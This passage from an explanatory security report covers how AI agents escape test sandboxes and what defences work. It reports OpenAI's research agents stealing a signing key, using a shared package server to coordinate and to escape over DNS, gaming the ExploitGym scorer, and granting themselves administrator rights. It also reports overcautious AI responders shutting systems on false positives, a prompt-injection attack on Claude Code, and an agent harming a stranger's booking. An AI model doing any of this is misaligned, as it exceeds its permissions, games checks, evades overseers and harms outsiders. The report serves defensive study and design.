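Automatic shutdown can also interrupt legitimate work. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four models as incident responders in 40 simulated cases that included misleading evidence from attackers. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek took containment action in every case, with false-positive rates of 90–97%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 85% of cases, with a false-positive rate of 72%. Newer models may do better, but an attacker could exploit an overcautious responder to shut down a company's systems. An automatic system should therefore start with steps that people can easily reverse, such as pausing one sandbox, rather than steps that could stop the business, such as disabling every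 employee's account.

### What to do first

If the developer's AI sidebar appears to be copying her conversations, her employer should:

1. Note the extension's identifier and version, and save a copy of its files if this takes only a few minutes.
2. Remove it from all managed browsers through the central policy.
3. End her sessions from a clean browser and change any passwords she used while it was installed.
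4. Revoke any OAuth grants the extension obtained.
5. Replace keys that appeared in pages or chats it could read, and check who else had it.

Removal comes before the new passwords because the extension might copy those too.

For a stolen OAuth grant, the order is different:

1. Revoke the application's grants for all users and block the application, so that nobody reconnects it.
2. End the affected user's sessions and change her password, in case the thief has taken over the account.
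3. Look for anything the thief added, such as mail-forwarding rules, further grants or new access keys.
4. Use the logs to find out what the thief opened, and replace any passwords and keys in that data.
5. Contact the supplier and tell anyone else whose data was exposed.

Changing the password first can leave the thief connected, since some grants survive it.

If the environment that runs the agent's code is compromised, the operator should:

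1. Cut its network connections from outside the sandbox and block new launches of the same job.
2. Pause the machine and copy its disk, memory and logs.
3. Revoke every credential that the code held or could have reached.
4. Search shared caches, storage and account lists for anything the code left behind.
5. Rebuild from a trusted image without reusing the old storage.
6. Repeat the boundary tests and have a named person approve the restart.

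A second person can revoke credentials while the first copies the evidence. If the code is destroying data, stopping it matters more than preserving its memory. Blocking new launches requires knowing where every copy runs. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. It then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

### Why access can survive deletion

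Uninstalling an AI tool doesn't necessarily cancel its OAuth grant, so whoever holds the refresh token may keep access until the developer or an administrator revokes the grant at Google.

Deleting an attacker's account may not end their access either. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the package server's signing key, the secret that the server uses to mark access tokens as genuine. Six days later, other agents recovered a copy from the server's cache and issued themselves a new administrator token. They could have done this even if OpenAI had deleted every account the earlier agents created. To end this kind of access, the operator has to replace the signing key, make the server reject tokens signed with the old one, and try an old token to confirm it no longer works.

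## Are stronger boundaries enough for highly capable agents?

In July, OpenAI's agents regained internet access less than two days after staff rebuilt the package server. Some security specialists blame a badly designed boundary, which better engineering could fix. Others think agents this capable will eventually find a way through almost any boundary.

### Bad design or capable models?

The security engineer Marius Horatau, in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), calls the incident an ordinary failure of security design. Browser makers have long assumed that an attacker will eventually break their sandbox, so they limit what the attacker can do next. OpenAI instead let all its agents share one server with an internet connection. The agents could turn it into a message board without exploiting any flaw, because they already had permission to write to it. Horatau thinks most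 mid-size companies would recognise similar weaknesses in their own systems.

Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, believes that an openly available model from 2025, with suitable tools, could have carried out this kind of escape and attack in most networks.

Horatau is right about the design, and OpenAI has since removed both the shared login and the server. Ptacek's claim is harder to accept. He made it on 22 July, a month before OpenAI's technical report described how many previously unknown flaws the agents had found. In the container tests by AISI and Oxford, the 2025 models never solved the two hardest levels. A weaker model could probably have built the message board but might not have escaped through the rebuilt server.

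Better isolation has also failed against recent models. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who had GPT-5.6-Cyber try to escape and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Even giving the machine a display adds code that the agent can attack. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a new offline environment and how the company had its strongest models attack it. The models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

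A research model had already found a gap without being asked to look for one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This is probably the episode that the cryptographer Matthew Green describes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), in which an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. When it happened, OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its network.

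On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes, the company now accepts that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and it doesn't claim that its new environments are impossible to breach. It combines them with alignment training, safety reviews and constant monitoring.

Green also worries that agents could pass harmful instructions to one another. In a passage that Willison quotes, he points out that OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but left instructions in a shared package cache that changed what other agents did. He argues that if email, Slack or shared documents took the place of the cache, personal agents would have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads itself from one system to the next. A network filter would do little to stop it, because the harmful text would travel through services the agents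 are allowed to use. Green adds that OpenAI's researchers have shown models passing on such self-copying instructions, though he knows of no case outside tests.

Specialists who favour disconnected test environments argue that an agent can't misuse a connection that doesn't exist. Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl told Alspach that developers who build models with advanced hacking skills have a responsibility to protect everyone else when they test them. Physical disconnection would also have prevented the use of DNS in September, but it isn't an option for an agent that has to answer email.

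### Do independent layers multiply protection?

OpenAI recommends several overlapping, independent controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. If an attacker gets past each of three independent barriers in 1 of 20 attempts, she gets past all three in 1 of 8,000.

Now suppose all three barriers trust the same package server, or one administrator's account can switch them all off. Call the chance that an attempt captures this shared weak point *c*, and the chance of getting past a single barrier *p*. With *n* barriers, the chance of getting out is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 20, this gives:

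| Barriers | Chance of capturing the shared weak point | Chance of getting out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 1 in 8,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 99 |
| 6 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 890 |

Doubling the number of barriers makes almost no difference while the shared weak point remains. Making that weak point ten times harder to compromise cuts the risk roughly ninefold. The figures are invented, but a company whose barriers share a package server or an administrator should generally fix that before adding another.

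Multiplying the probabilities is also only correct if an attacker who fails has to start over. If she has to get past all three barriers in a single attempt, she needs 8,000 attempts on average. If she can keep her progress after each success, she needs about 20 attempts per barrier, or 60 in total. OpenAI's agents often kept their progress by storing tools and stolen keys where later agents could find them, and one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

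Detection can restore some of the lost protection if someone acts on the alert and removes what the attacker has gained before she reaches the next barrier. Alderson, in an essay on AI safety and security, warns that detection is not containment. He cites Anthropic's admission that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. OpenAI's system now automatically pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and that output stops if the control system becomes unavailable.

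### What makes an agent test the boundary?

The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The figure doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the escape. Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, and hard tasks keep agents working longer. OpenAI found that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to join the board, so the effects of difficulty and working time are hard to separate. METR and Redwood Research found that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. The agents then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, so unsolved tasks were not their only motive.

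Agents had also tried to get around the boundary months earlier, in training unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to make the package server fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it.

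Training sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a website that gave it no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the computer, made itself an administrator and changed the time. It received a positive reward, which makes similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such probing increased during one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack.

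Anthropic has tested this effect more directly. It trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outsiders. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The comparison is good evidence that flawed training can make a model more dangerous. It can't show how much flawed training contributed to the real incidents, since Anthropic deliberately chose environments that could reward cheating.

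### Better tasks and clearer instructions

After the July incident, OpenAI found that the system prompt (the standing instructions) and harness that customers use can cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This reduction is relative to the rate in research runs. For example, if 20 of 100 research runs included such an attack, fewer than 1 in 500 runs with the production set-up would include one.

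OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It doesn't give the number of runs or the underlying rates, and it doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the harness. It also credits the Codex harness in one passage and the ChatGPT harness in another. Even if the result holds, it may not be enough for a large test. A hundredfold reduction in the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would leave about seven, and a single agent found the 14 access tokens and shared them with the rest.

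Anthropic's advice to use solvable tasks and phrase limits as instructions takes little effort and is worth following, but neither measure can guarantee that an agent stays within its boundaries. A task that is solvable in principle may still be too hard for the model, and a server may go down halfway through. An instruction works only if the model follows it, and in Anthropic's own tests Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after identifying the systems as real. A firewall blocks the connection regardless of the model's reasoning. Giving agents an acceptable way to stop would also help, since OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the factors behind the incident.

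### What restriction costs the developers

OpenAI's restrictions have delayed its work considerably. In August the company reported pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It had also put its largest planned run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The September pause added about 11 more days, and OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra until it met the company's safety standards.

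Researchers also lost access to some tools. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work case by case. At first it blocked all outbound traffic from the affected containers, so agents there couldn't install packages or browse. Work that depends on live web pages now needs individual approval, and high-risk work can't use them.

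Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, stopped training in higher-risk environments. In the spring it had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating. Product teams stopped developing most new features while 150 product engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

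Neither company has given a total cost for these controls, so outsiders can't tell whether a cheaper set would have worked as well. The closest available figure is OpenAI's monitoring overhead of about 20%, which covers only computing. Weak boundaries are expensive too. OpenAI had to rebuild a research cluster after the July incident, and EconoTimes reports that California is suing the company over what the state counts as at least 80 escapes from test environments.

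### How much of this applies to an office agent?

The escape rates don't apply to an assistant that drafts reports or repairs software tests, because the agents in the July tests were told to attack something and ran with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's rules for evaluators don't cover customers who use its safeguarded models, and OpenAI stresses that its research settings differ from those its customers use.

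Some of the findings also apply to office agents. One of the agents that tried to misuse OpenAI's package server in May had been filling in a spreadsheet, and office agents run into broken links and missing files every day. A shared login or an overlooked connection is just as useful to an agent acting on an attacker's instructions as to one trying to pass a test.

Product safeguards can fail as well. According to Willison, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode in August 2026 that he said worked about 80% of the time. It tricked the agent into running a hostile file from a downloaded archive. In a few runs, Claude detected the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command. Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted outbound traffic and no access to the user's keys.

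A sandbox doesn't determine what an agent may do in the systems it has to use. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) makes this point about the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The agent had permission to use the booking service, but nothing limited it to its own user's reservations. CoSAI wants each permission to specify the user, action and resource. It also wants an agent that delegates work to pass on no more authority than it has.

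Anthropic divides the risk from its agents into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one could do. It reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents receive more access. A company with ordinary office agents has more control over the damage than the likelihood. If its sandbox is already set up correctly, it will probably gain more by restricting what its agents' accounts can access and requiring approval for irreversible actions than by paying for a disconnected network.
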